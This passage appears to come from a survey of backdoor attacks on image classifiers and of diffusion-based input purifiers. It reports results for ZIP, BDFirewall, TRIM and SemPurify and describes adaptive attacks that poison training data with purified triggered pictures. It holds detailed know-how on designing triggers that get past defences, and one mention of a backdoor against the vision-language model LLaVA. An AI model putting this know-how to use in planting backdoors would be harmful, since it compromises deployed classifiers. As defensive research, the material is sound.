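| Blur only | 78.95% | 79.41% | 25.57% |
| Blur, then DDNM | 85.37% | 93.37% | 15.46% |
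| Blur, then DiffPure | 75.89% | 13.53% | 73.98% |
| ZIP | 81.42% | 8.35% | 78.36% |

DDNM gave the best clean accuracy of the four purifiers but also the highest attack success rate, above that of the blurred pictures alone. DiffPure, which doesn't copy the coarse layer back in at each step, stopped most of the attack but lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. ZIP's result against the overlay therefore seems to depend on relaxing the guidance, which lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points compared with DDNM.

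The choice between DDNM and ZIP made little difference for the 9×9 patch because the blur had already disabled the patch. The attack success rate was 9.14% with DDNM and 7.55% with ZIP.

The choice of *λ* also weakens the claim that ZIP needs no knowledge of the attack. Shi and colleagues say they set it to reach a good similarity score, but the value differed by type of attack. A defender who sees a single suspicious picture doesn't know which type was used.

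### ZIP against fixed attacks

The main experiments used ResNet-34 classifiers and poisoned 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the patches were 2×2 pixels, and ZIP combined blurring with grayscale conversion. The table shows ASR, with benign accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | Blur only | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98% (82.31%) | 9.34% (62.89%) | 21.78% (58.19%) | 5.53% (78.97%) |
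| Blended | 99.96% (80.26%) | 2.28% (58.97%) | 3.04% (55.91%) | 7.75% (72.62%) |
| PhysicalBA | 98.73% (85.30%) | 90.50% (82.84%) | 1.09% (41.84%) | 4.33% (80.10%) |

PhysicalBA, the patch trigger trained under spatial transformations to make it robust, kept a 90.50% success rate against ShrinkPad but only 4.33% against ZIP. ZIP's blur alone averaged out the patch but also halved clean accuracy. The diffusion model then restored nearly all of that accuracy without restoring the patch.

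Purification worked less well against Blended than the ASR suggests. The classifier correctly labeled only 57.98% of the triggered pictures, against 72.62% of the clean ones, so the overlay was still disturbing it after purification.

When Shi and colleagues compared transformations on Imagenette, converting images to grey alone left the Blended attack with a success rate of 99.40%, as expected if the overlay's brightness pattern survives. Blurring over 2×2 blocks cut the rate to 26.11%, and blurring over 4×4 blocks cut it to 8.35%. An overlay of independent random values keeps about a third of its energy in grey, a quarter after 2×2 pooling and a sixteenth after 4×4 pooling. The difference between a third and a quarter is too small to explain the gap between 99.40% and 26.11%. More likely, conversion to grey leaves the fine pattern in place, whereas pooling turns it into soft blotches that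 the network never saw in training.

The main Imagenette results use 2×2 blocks for BadNets and 4×4 blocks for the other two attacks. Using 4×4 blocks for all three would have given similar success rates, between 7.15% and 10.91%.

### When the trigger doesn't fit the assumption

ZIP's argument assumes that a trigger is faint, consists of fine detail and is unlike anything in natural pictures. *BDFirewall* tested ZIP on several triggers that do not consist of fine detail. The table shows ASR after ZIP. ISSBA adds invisible noise that differs from picture to picture, and LF is a smooth pattern designed to avoid high-frequency artefacts.

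| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 1.42% | 5.96% |
| BppAttack | 3.39% | 1.29% |
| LF | 77.91% | 97.61% |
| SIG | 92.70% | 91.30% |

Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded on more than 96% of triggered pictures. With the defence, the two smooth triggers mostly survived but the two fine ones didn't, which is consistent with the corollary.

A large patch violates the first condition. In *Beyond Small Patches*, enlarging the patch from 3×3 to 7×7 raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 after ZIP from 5.56% to 39.12% for BadNets and from 23.66% to 71.12% for the spatially hardened patch. This fits the block argument, since a wider patch fills whole pooling blocks.

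The published figures for small patches differ, however. *BDFirewall* reports that BadNets with a 3×3 patch kept a success rate of 81.10% against ZIP on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.56% in *Beyond Small Patches* and the 5.53% that Shi and colleagues found for a 2×2 patch. The classifiers and patch patterns differed, and the guidance strength may have too. For Blended on ten ImageNet classes, *Beyond Small Patches* reports 88.12%, close to the DDNM result and far from ZIP's own 8.35%, but it describes the triggers in that comparison as 3×3 pixels, so its Blended may not be the same attack. One good result for ZIP against a named attack is therefore weak evidence that ZIP will stop the next version of that attack.

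The third condition fails when the trigger is something natural pictures contain, such as BATT's tilt, which survives ZIP because ZIP copies the coarse layer. Conversely, Shi and colleagues warn that ZIP may work less well on clean pictures outside the diffusion model's training distribution.

All these triggers were fixed before ZIP was applied. Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained on ZIP's outputs, and that attacker did much better.

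### Newer combinations

ZIP and BDMAE both date from 2023, and newer purifiers combine their ideas to cover more kinds of trigger. Like BDMAE, *BDFirewall* (2025) first locates patches and refills them, but it does so without querying the classifier. The defender trains a network on clean pictures with random patches pasted in, so that it learns to mark the regions that belong to the original picture. A second network handles overlays. It learns to treat the ordinary picture as noise and recover only the pattern blended into it, which the defence then subtracts from the input. Finally, the defence applies the light noise tested above to remove faint triggers such as WaNet's.

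The subtraction targets the coarse patterns that ZIP copies. On CIFAR-10, with the other two stages also running, it cut the success rate of SIG from 98.88% to 1.95% and that of Blended from 52.70% to 4.01%. Adding noise first blurred the edges that the patch locator relies on, and the success rate of BadNets rose from 2.38% to at least 24.95%.

Subtracting a reconstructed pattern also damages the picture. About 75% of pictures with the Blended or SIG trigger were classified correctly, compared with about 88% of clean pictures. The defender also needs clean pictures that resemble the real inputs. Training the networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered average clean accuracy by 5.31 points and raised SIG's success rate to 8.41%.

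TRIM, the defence in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), also locates the trigger and refills it, but it replaces BDMAE's fixed grid with regions from a segmentation model, which outlines objects and other distinct areas. It refills one region at a time, checks whether the label changes, and then repairs all the regions that changed it. On CIFAR-10, the 7×7 BadNets patch succeeded 0.55% of the time against TRIM, but triggers that differ from picture to picture still succeeded 16.34% of the time.

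TRIM can miss a weak trigger when a stronger one is also present, because removing the weak one alone doesn't change the label. It also skips every region larger than a quarter of the picture, since such a region probably holds the main object or the background. It would therefore not examine a trigger that fills one of those regions.

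## Triggers made of natural image content

A purifier that relies on an image prior rebuilds each input to look more like an ordinary photograph. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a trigger that could appear in an ordinary photograph, since the prior does little to remove such content. Researchers call these triggers "natural" or "semantic", but the words cover three different properties, each of which should help against different purifiers.

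### Three ways to match natural pictures

A low-frequency trigger has most of its energy in coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, as photographs do. A plausible trigger is something a viewer would accept as normal, such as a reflection in a window, a colour cast or a flower beside a dog. A triggered picture is probable if a generative model assigns it a high density, meaning that the model would often produce pictures like it.

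A trigger can have one of these properties without the others. SIG's smooth stripes are low-frequency, but they don't resemble anything found in a photograph. An Instagram-style filter looks plausible, but JPEG compression cut its success rate from 99.14% to 23.16% in a test described below.

| Property | Purifiers it should get past | Purifiers that should still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | JPEG, blurring and restoring (ZIP), autoencoders | Subtracting a reconstructed overlay (BDFirewall) |
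| Plausible | Blurring and restoring, noising and denoising | Locating and refilling (BDMAE, TRIM) |
| Probable | Noising and denoising (DiffPure, SampDetox) | JPEG or blurring, if the trigger is fine detail |

Low-frequency triggers survive ZIP because it copies the coarse layer of the input, including the trigger. If the trigger is a plausible object, such as a flower, blurring reduces it to a coloured blob, which the diffusion model may well turn back into the object. BDMAE searches for regions that control the label, so it can find and repaint the flower, however ordinary it looks.

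The prediction about probable pictures follows from a formula for denoising. If *z* is a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* added, the best estimate of the original is

$$\hat x = z+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(z)$$

where *p_σ* is the density of noisy pictures. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so a denoiser moves each picture towards more probable ones. If the trigger doesn't make the picture less probable, the denoiser has little reason to remove it.

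### A colour cast

The best-tested natural trigger is both low-frequency and plausible. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts the colour of every pixel by the same small amount. The attacker only poisons data and does not know the victim's network.

A large shift looks unnatural and a small one is hard for a model to learn, so the attacker has to search for a shift that avoids both problems. Jiang and colleagues train a substitute network for a few epochs with each candidate shift and measure how well it learns the poisoned pictures. They add a penalty if the shifted pictures differ too much from the originals on any of three similarity measures. They choose the shift using particle swarm optimization, a search method in which many candidates move towards the best ones found so far. On CIFAR-10 this took 1.79 hours, compared with 5.33 hours for a grid search.

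With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.55% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and lowered clean accuracy from 90.05% to 89.77%. A randomly chosen shift had a success rate of 92.02% on CIFAR-10 but only 83.54% on CIFAR-100, so searching for a shift matters more on the harder task.

Jiang and colleagues compared the attack with eight others on CIFAR-10. The table shows ASR for five of the nine attacks. ShrinkPad shrank the images by two pixels, and the JPEG quality was 75.

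| Trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blended overlay | 96.03% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 92.47% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| Instagram filter | 99.14% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

The reflection and filter triggers also look natural and survive ShrinkPad, but JPEG compression cuts their success by at least half. How natural a trigger looks therefore does not predict whether it survives compression.

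The colour shift survives JPEG well because a uniform shift changes only the flat pattern (0, 0) in each block. The cosine transform multiplies a uniform shift by 8, so a shift of 5 levels in a colour channel changes this pattern's coefficient by 40. JPEG's standard colour table has a step of 9 for this coefficient at quality 75, so the rounded value moves by four or five steps and the decoder reproduces the shift almost exactly. Halving the resolution of the colour channels doesn't affect the shift either, because neighbouring pixels have all changed by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues apply the shift in the LUV colour space, where a uniform shift becomes only roughly uniform in JPEG's channels, so this argument is approximate.

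The three input-altering defences in that comparison, ShrinkPad, JPEG and DeepSweep, do not regenerate the picture. ZIP should also perform badly, because averaging a block of pixels leaves a uniform shift unchanged. The smooth LF pattern usually survived ZIP, which supports this, though a direct test would be better evidence.

A defender who suspects a colour trigger can add a random colour shift to every input. Jiang and colleagues tried this with 50 different shifts. It worked only when the shift happened to point away from the trigger and cancelled it. Otherwise it had little effect, or even raised ASR and lowered clean accuracy. Subtracting each picture's own average colour would be more reliable, since the average contains the whole shift. But this also removes the picture's natural colour balance, which would probably reduce the classifier's accuracy unless it was trained on pictures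 altered this way.

### An object that belongs in the scene

An attacker can also insert a real thing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, automate this with generative models. Their attacker only poisons data and proceeds in three steps:

1. A language model lists common objects that look natural with the dataset's classes. The attacker keeps those that an image editor can insert successfully in at least half of a set of trial pictures.
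2. The image editor adds the chosen object to each picture to be poisoned, with a position, size and lighting that suit the scene.
3. A vision-language model checks that the object is present and fits the background. If it fails, the editor tries again.

The trigger is a kind of object, such as a red flower, so its pixels differ in every picture. The network can't rely on one exact pattern and has to learn what the object looks like.

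On 15 dog breeds from ImageNet, with 5% of the training set poisoned, a red flower trigger had an ASR of 95.65% and a dog harness 89.69%. Wang, Chen and colleagues then printed triggered pictures and photographed the prints. On these photographs, the flower's ASR was 97.62%, compared with 26.19% for the Blended overlay and 0% for the BadNets patch. The percentages are consistent with a test on 42 photographs, so small differences mean little, but the flower's lead over these two triggers is large. WaNet's ASR was 76.19%, but its network recognised only a third of the clean prints.

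They also tested blur, added noise and JPEG compression at qualities from 1 to 30, and the flower kept the highest ASR overall. Forty participants tried to tell pictures with an inserted harness from pictures of dogs that really wore one, and were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Tests with these distortions give weaker evidence than a test with a generative purifier would. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test with a defence for object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture. The defence makes 45 damaged copies of each input by applying 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths. A diffusion model restores each copy, the detector runs on all of them, and the defence keeps only detections that at least ten results agree on. Zeng and colleagues tested it against a black-and-white chessboard patch and then against a Poké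 Ball sticker, which they chose because the restoration model might mistake it for a real object. The table gives ASR after the defence, averaged over two detectors and two datasets.

| What the backdoor makes the detector do | Chessboard | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabel objects | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Miss objects | 23.3% | 25.1% |
| Report objects that aren't there | 0% | 15.8% |

The sticker survives more often than the chessboard in all three attacks, though only slightly more often when the backdoor makes the detector miss objects. The defence still works in most cases. The sticker's plain areas of colour may explain part of the difference, because a coarse shape is harder to destroy than a chessboard. Zeng and colleagues found a solid white square even harder to remove than the sticker, although the defence cut its success by more than 60%. A white square is not a natural object, so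 in this test being low-frequency helped a trigger more than being plausible.

*BadToken* (2025) reports a related failure in LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. The triggers were noise, a patch, a watermark and a logo. ZIP weakened the attack but did not remove it, and patches in particular reappeared in the restored pictures.

### Probable to the purifier, improbable to the classifier

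It might seem that an attacker should always aim for triggered pictures that are as probable as possible. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, short for Density-aware Sample-specific Attack, argue for the opposite. They ask what a perfect classifier would learn from a poisoned training set. Let *ρ* be the poisoning rate, *p*(*x*) the density of clean pictures and *p̃*(*x*) the density of triggered ones. If clean pictures at *x* never belong to the target class, the share of training pictures there with the label *t* is

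$$\mu_t(x)=\frac{\rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}$$

Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the data. Where clean and triggered pictures are equally common, *r* is 1 and only 1% of the labels are *t*, so the classifier ignores the backdoor. For half the labels to be *t*, *r* must be 99. The attacker therefore wants triggered pictures to fall where clean ones are rare. This also helps clean accuracy, because the wrong labels are then far from ordinary inputs.

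DSA uses a small network to produce a different perturbation for each picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 grey levels. A second network estimates *r*. The attacker alternates between updating this estimate and adjusting the perturbations to move triggered pictures into sparser regions. A small extra term also pushes the triggered pictures towards what a clean classifier would label as the target class.

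On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%. The backdoor was especially hard to remove by repairing the network. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was 87.8% after fine-tuning on a small clean set with the FST method, while the highest ASR among six other attacks was 13.8%. Clean pictures rarely fall in the region where the backdoor sits, so training on them hardly changes the classifier's behaviour there.

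Purification is a different matter because a denoiser moves improbable images towards probable ones, and the results are consistent with this. SampDetox cut DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.97%. This was the highest rate among the seven attacks, ahead of WaveAttack at 7.61% and BadNets at 2.23%, but DSA still failed about five times out of six. Wang, Li and Wong describe SampDetox as a step before training, whereas Yu and colleagues run it on test inputs, so 16.97% may not be the rate a defender would see when cleaning inputs.

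An attacker would like a trigger that is probable under the purifier's density but rare under the classifier's. This is possible because the two models are usually trained on different pictures. For example, the millions of varied photographs used to train a diffusion model include plenty of red flowers, but a training set of 15 dog breeds includes very few, so a dog beside a red flower meets both conditions. A defender can close this gap by training the purifier on the classifier's own data, though such a purifier might also damage unusual clean pictures.

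### A trigger inside the diffusion model

InvLBA, the attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, comes closest to making triggered pictures probable. It targets people who enlarge a small dataset with synthetic pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent. The attacker takes a picture's latent, adds noise up to an intermediate step, and changes the noisy latent *z_t* to

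$$z_t'=(1+w)\,z_t+b$$

with the same *w* and *b* for every picture and a limit on the size of the change. Stable Diffusion then finishes denoising and decodes the result. The attacker learns *w* and *b* by making a frozen classifier assign the decoded pictures to the target class. The final denoising steps shape the trigger, so it comes out as part of a picture that the model itself has produced.

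The attack poisons 20% of the target class and leaves every label correct. Its attack success rate averaged 71.74% across six datasets, compared with 25.31% for the best earlier clean-label attack. When 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image out of five, they chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing.

Cleaning the training data with DataElixir reduced InvLBA's success on three of the datasets from 72–98% to 51–82%. Among the natural triggers here, InvLBA survived diffusion-based cleaning best. As with compression, a network trained on cleaned data can learn any consistent trace of the trigger, whereas a trigger cleaned at test time must still resemble the intact one to work. These results therefore don't show how InvLBA would fare against an input purifier.

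DataElixir also uses labels to identify poisoned pictures and regenerates only those. InvLBA's pictures all have correct labels, so DataElixir may have missed many of them. If so, the attack survived because the diffusion model never processed those pictures.

### Six purifiers compared

The broadest comparison of purifiers is the one that Yu and colleagues (2026) ran for SemPurify, their own defence. SemPurify assumes that blurring destroys triggers and that the difficulty lies in restoring the right content afterwards:

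1. An image-tagging model called RAM extracts a list of tags, such as "church" and "sky", and an embedding, a set of numbers that describes the picture in more detail.
2. The defence blurs the picture.
3. A version of Stable Diffusion generates a sharp picture, using the blurred one for structure and the tags and embedding for content.

Yu and colleagues tested it alongside ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette. The attacks were BadNets, PhysicalBA, WaNet and two overlays. One overlay, which they call Blended, is random noise at 20% opacity. The other, Semantic Blended, is a cartoon at 10% opacity, with Hello Kitty on the small images and a blue elephant on the large ones. The table shows ASR for the two overlays.

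| Purifier | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, cartoon | GTSRB, noise | GTSRB, cartoon | Imagenette, noise | Imagenette, cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.56% | 1.57% | 3.58% | 29.31% | 10.50% | 2.46% |
| BDMAE | 30.51% | 97.00% | 17.67% | 98.20% | 57.03% | 0.68% |
| ZIP | 1.60% | 1.23% | 3.42% | 11.55% | 4.58% | 15.77% |
| DataElixir | 0.97% | 0.89% | 2.28% | 6.04% | 96.66% | 1.30% |
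| SampDetox | 0.72% | 1.19% | 2.82% | 10.41% | 97.71% | 1.19% |
| SemPurify | 1.17% | 2.37% | 0.15% | 5.27% | 0.28% | 6.11% |

BDMAE's 97% on CIFAR-10 fits its design, since BDMAE refills at most a quarter of the picture and the cartoon covers all of it. On GTSRB, the cartoon survived all six purifiers more often than the noise did. On Imagenette, it survived more often only against ZIP and SemPurify, the two that blur. Blurring averages out random noise but leaves the broad shapes of a cartoon, so this again looks like an effect of frequency. "Semantic" here means only that the overlay is a recognisable picture, since the combined image, such as a faint elephant over a photograph of a church, is hardly plausible.

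SampDetox's results for the noise overlay, 0.72% on CIFAR-10 and 97.71% on Imagenette, show why a purifier should not be tested on small pictures alone. Picture size probably explains the gap. A 256×256 Imagenette picture has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so at the same strength per pixel the overlay stands out from added noise by eight times as many standard deviations. Noise that hides the trigger in a small picture therefore leaves it easy to detect in a large one. SampDetox also changed the large pictures less, judging by clean accuracy, which fell by about one point on Imagenette and almost 11 on CIFAR-10. DataElixir left clean accuracy unchanged on Imagenette, which suggests it flagged few pictures and let the overlay through.

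Averaged over the five attacks, SemPurify had a poisoned accuracy of 85.00% on CIFAR-10, 85.76% on GTSRB and 82.57% on Imagenette. The next best purifiers reached 74.45%, 75.29% and 78.79%. Yu and colleagues include pictures from the target class when they calculate poisoned accuracy, so an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ASR of 100% still scores 10%. This raises all the figures slightly but hardly affects the ranking.

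Low ASR again did not mean that a defence was usable. ShrinkPad's average ASR on GTSRB was 8.45%, but clean accuracy averaged only 51.44%. ShrinkPad also appeared to stop the hardened PhysicalBA patch on that dataset, but with the same loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the patch survived ShrinkPad about as well as it had in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, about half as long as ZIP. SampDetox took 12.2 seconds and DataElixir took 15.3, both too slow for use in a moving car.

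None of the five attacks uses an inserted object or a colour cast, and SemPurify may be particularly vulnerable to inserted objects. The defence tags the picture's contents and then instructs the generator to restore them. In Yu and colleagues' example, a patch on a picture of a church added the harmless tags "daylight" and "lead to". A red flower would probably add the tag "flower", which would explicitly instruct the generator to keep the trigger.

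An ablation on Imagenette supports the general concern that detail which makes a restoration faithful can also carry the trigger. Against the cartoon overlay, SemPurify had an ASR of 0.31% with the tags alone and 6.96% with the embedding alone. The tags could hardly describe the faint elephant, while the embedding apparently passed some of it on. But the classifier recognised only 56.78% of clean pictures with the tags alone, compared with 73.42% with the embedding.

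### Triggers that occur by accident

A trigger made of natural image content will sometimes appear in clean pictures. If the trigger is a red flower, a dog photographed beside a real one would get the attacker's label, and a user who noticed might investigate. This is a serious drawback of natural triggers, and it also limits how common a trigger can be in the training data.

The formula for *μ_t* covers this case. If a share *q* of the clean training pictures contains the object, and none of them belongs to the target class, then *r* equals *q* and the label *t* accounts for the following share of the training pictures with the object, at a poisoning rate of 5%:

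| Clean pictures that contain the object | Share labelled with the target class |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |

An object that appears in one of every ten clean images makes a poor trigger, because most images containing it have correct labels. In the dog experiment, the harness, which real dogs often wear, had a lower ASR than the red flower. The formula would predict this, though the image editor may also have drawn flowers better than harnesses.

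The evidence on accidental activation is indirect. Wang, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs with each real trigger object, and between 59% and 100% of them activated the backdoor, depending on the object, the network and the poisoning rate. At a 5% poisoning rate, between 59% and 68% did. The networks had learned the triggers from generated flowers, nuts and strawberries, not real ones. An object that gets into the frame by chance should therefore often activate the backdoor too.

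Clean accuracy may not reveal the problem. If 1% of clean pictures contain a red flower and 65% of those activate the backdoor, accuracy falls by at most 0.65 points, or about five pictures in the dog dataset's 750-image test set. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that their attack lowered clean accuracy by less than 2%, a drop that could include accidental activations at this rate.

A colour cast is more open to the objection that clean images can activate the trigger by accident, because lighting tints many photographs. When Jiang and colleagues added random colour shifts to inputs, some shifts lowered clean accuracy and raised ASR together, as one would expect if they had tinted clean images towards the trigger. They also found that poisoning 10% of GTSRB instead of 5% cut clean accuracy from 93.36% to 87.60%. Accidental activation could explain both results, but they did not count how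 many clean images were classified as the target class in either experiment.

One response is to choose a trigger object that is rare in the images the classifier will see, such as a flower of an unusual colour. Rarity also makes the backdoor easier to learn, as the table shows, but the purifier's model may have rarely seen a very unusual object and might not restore it.

The attacker can also make the trigger rarer in clean pictures by requiring a combination of objects. If two objects each appear in 1% of clean pictures, independently of each other, both appear in 0.01%. The reduction would be much smaller for objects that tend to occur together, such as a harness and a lead. With a combination, the attacker also has to include training pictures that contain only one of the objects and keep their true labels, or the network may respond to either object alone.

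Generating a different trigger for each picture helps prevent accidental activation only in some designs. DSA's perturbations come from the attacker's own network, and an ordinary camera is very unlikely to produce one. Wang, Chen and colleagues' flowers also differ from picture to picture, but that variety trains the network to respond to any red flower. This makes the trigger robust to printing and photographing, but also more likely to be activated by accident.

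## Attackers who train against the purifier or tamper with it

A trigger made of natural content survives because purifiers tend to leave such content alone. An attacker who has a copy of the victim's purifier can test a trigger directly instead of relying on that tendency. ZIP uses a diffusion model that OpenAI released, and BDMAE uses public masked autoencoders, so anyone can pass a triggered picture through the same network and check the output. Some attackers supply the purifier themselves.

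### What the attacker knows, and when

An adaptive backdoor attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the purifier. The attacker may know only the method, or may also have the exact weights and settings. Many purifiers use random noise, and an attacker who also knows the random seed that determines this noise can predict the output for any picture.

| The attacker knows | Use before training | Use at test time |
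|---|---|---|
| The method | Imitate the purifier with a similar model and poison the training set with its outputs | Choose pictures and trigger strengths that survive the imitation |
| The method and the weights | Purify pictures just as the victim will, apart from the noise | Estimate how often a given picture will succeed |
| The method, the weights and the seed | Little more, because the backdoor has to work with noise drawn later | Submit only pictures that are certain to succeed |

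The test-time entries apply only if the attacker also has the classifier or a good imitation of it. Such an attacker could use the classifier's gradients to compute a separate perturbation for each picture, but that is an adversarial-example attack, which needs no backdoor.

Purifiers differ in how easily an attacker can copy them. BDMAE decides what to repaint partly from the classifier's predictions, so a poison-only attacker would have to imitate the classifier as well. A defender who uses BDFirewall trains its networks privately on a small set of clean pictures, so the attacker would normally know the method but not the weights. Keeping the weights private may not protect much, because networks trained on different pictures seem to clean in much the same way. When *BDFirewall* trained these networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate rose by only 1.14 points.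 An attacker's own copy might therefore be close enough to train against.

### Poisoning with purified pictures

An ordinary backdoor fails behind a purifier because the classifier learned the intact trigger and then receives a damaged one. An attacker can address this by adding the trigger to some training images, running the purifier on them, and then giving them the target label. The classifier learns to use whatever trace the purifier consistently leaves as the trigger.

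ZIP's blur, for example, turns a sharp dot into a faint smudge. A classifier trained only on the sharp dot has not learned to react to the smudge, but training on the smudge can teach it to.

If *P_ξ* is the purifier with random noise *ξ*, a careful attacker would want the classifier to minimise

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_w(P_\xi(x)),y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_w(P_\xi(G(x))),t\big)\Big]$$

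The middle term covers clean pictures that have also gone through the purifier and keep their true labels. Without it, every purified picture in the training set has the label *t*, and the network may learn the marks the purifier leaves as the trigger, as it can with ShrinkPad's black border.

Training against the purifier can work only if purified triggered images still differ from purified clean ones. A low attack success rate with an ordinary trigger does not show that purification removes this difference, because the classifier may never have been trained on the damaged trigger.

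The attack takes little compute, because a poison-only attacker needs no gradients and only has to run the purifier on the pictures to be poisoned. At the speeds Yu and colleagues report, purifying 5% of CIFAR-10 would take about 40 minutes with ZIP (about one second per picture) and just under 11 hours with DataElixir.

### ZIP's enhanced-attack test

Shi and colleagues tried this attack, which they called an enhanced attack, on their own defence. The attacker knew the method, the transformations and the diffusion model, and only poisoned data. They added a trigger to 5% of the training pictures, purified these with ZIP using blur and greyscale together, gave them the target label, and trained a classifier from scratch. At test time, the attacker added the original trigger and the defender purified the picture with new random noise.

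The triggers were the 2×2 patch and the random overlay from the main experiments. The clean accuracies match those of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first row gives ZIP's results against the ordinary attack, and the other rows are for the enhanced attack.

| Purifier at test time | Patch: BA | Patch: ASR | Patch: PA | Overlay: BA | Overlay: ASR | Overlay: PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, ZIP (blur and grey) | 78.97% | 5.53% | 79.10% | 72.62% | 7.75% | 57.98% |
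| None | 82.36% | 24.00% | 76.05% | 85.42% | 21.83% | 48.30% |
| ShrinkPad | 69.32% | 10.34% | 70.44% | 75.10% | 11.71% | 47.13% |
| Blur without restoration | 80.58% | 31.41% | 70.70% | 78.47% | 63.61% | 37.04% |
| ZIP (blur and grey) | 58.01% | 79.89% | 28.02% | 75.79% | 75.21% | 33.01% |
| ZIP (blur) | 82.39% | 18.47% | 77.29% | 81.63% | 28.83% | 51.32% |
| ZIP (grey) | 63.26% | 73.52% | 32.91% | 73.80% | 40.71% | 36.22% |

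When the defender used the same version of ZIP as the attacker, the attack's success rate rose from 5.53% to 79.89% for the patch and from 7.75% to 75.21% for the overlay. The attacker did not need the seed. Shi and colleagues' figure for poisoned accuracy is inflated because it includes pictures that really belong to the target class. The classifier recognised only about 20% of the remaining pictures with the patch.

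The patch attack lowered clean accuracy behind ZIP to 58.01%, about 21 points lower than with the ordinary attack, and a defender would notice such a loss. Shi and colleagues purified only the poisoned training pictures, so the network probably learned to associate the look of a purified picture with the target class. Even if every misclassified clean picture went to the target class, that would be 47% of the pictures from other classes, whereas 80% of the triggered pictures went there. At least 33 points of the success rate must therefore come from what ZIP left of the patch.

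The overlay result does not have this flaw. Clean accuracy behind ZIP was 75.79%, slightly higher than with the ordinary attack, so the network seems to have learned the remains of the overlay rather than the marks of the purifier. The results for blur without restoration support this, rising from 3.04% with the ordinary attack to 63.61% with the enhanced one. The blurred overlay activates the backdoor once the network has seen something like it in training.

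### Changing the transformation

Shi and colleagues conclude that a defender can mitigate the attack by switching to a different transformation and recommend using diverse ones, but their figures support this only for blur. ZIP with blur alone cut the patch's success rate to 18.47% with no loss of clean accuracy, while ZIP with greyscale alone left it at 73.52%. A defender who chose at random among the three versions of ZIP would face an average success rate of 57% for the patch and 48% for the overlay.

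An attacker can also prepare for a defender who chooses at random. Li, Zhai and colleagues dealt with ShrinkPad's random positions by training on many of them, and an attacker could purify some of the poisoned pictures with each version of ZIP. Shi and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test an attacker who trained on the blur-only version, which did best in their table, so blur alone may have worked well only because the attacker had prepared for something else.

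Other choices also make the test easier on the defence than a determined attacker would:

- Both triggers consist mostly of fine detail, which ZIP removes best. Smooth stripes succeed against ZIP more than 90% of the time without any adaptation.
- The poisoned pictures include no triggered pictures in their original form. As a result, the backdoor mostly fails when there is no purifier, with success rates of 24.00% and 21.83%. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack kept both original and compressed copies and worked on both.
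- The attacker supplies data only. One who supplied the model could also add purified clean pictures and weight each part of the loss.

ZIP's success rates of 75% to 80% are therefore better read as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

The test also leaves out a shortcut that Shi and colleagues propose for speed. The defender can run the SCALE-UP detector first and purify only the pictures it flags, which made purification 39 times faster on average when 5% of the pictures were poisoned. But an attacker then only has to get past the detector, because ZIP never processes pictures that the detector passes.

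### Optimising the trigger through the purifier

Training on purified pictures leaves the trigger fixed. A stronger attacker would also choose the trigger so that what is left of it after purification is as easy as possible to learn. To do this, the attacker would minimise the loss above over both *G* and *w*, with a limit on how visible the trigger may be. This requires gradients through the whole purifier.

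This is hard when the purifier is a diffusion model, because the model applies the same large network many times and draws random noise. Li, Pang and colleagues, whose attack on purifiers is described below, found the combined diffusion model and classifier difficult to optimise directly, so they used an approximation. But the difficulty depends on the number of steps. InvLBA, the attack on synthetic training data from the previous section, learns its trigger through the last denoising steps of Stable Diffusion. ZIP uses 20 steps, and the last stage of BDFirewall removes its noise in one. A purifier with fewer steps is more practical to run, but attacking it also takes less computation.

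### Choosing from the known triggers

An attacker who has read about a defence can also adapt without any computation, by choosing the existing trigger that works best against it. The success rate of the best fixed trigger in a published comparison is therefore a rough measure of how the defence would fare against such an attacker. The figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | Most successful trigger | ASR |
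|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | Overlay of random values | 99.88% |
| ZIP | Label-consistent corner patches | 93.33% |
| TRIM | Fragments that differ from picture to picture | 16.34% |
| BDFirewall | Smooth low-frequency pattern | 4.41% |

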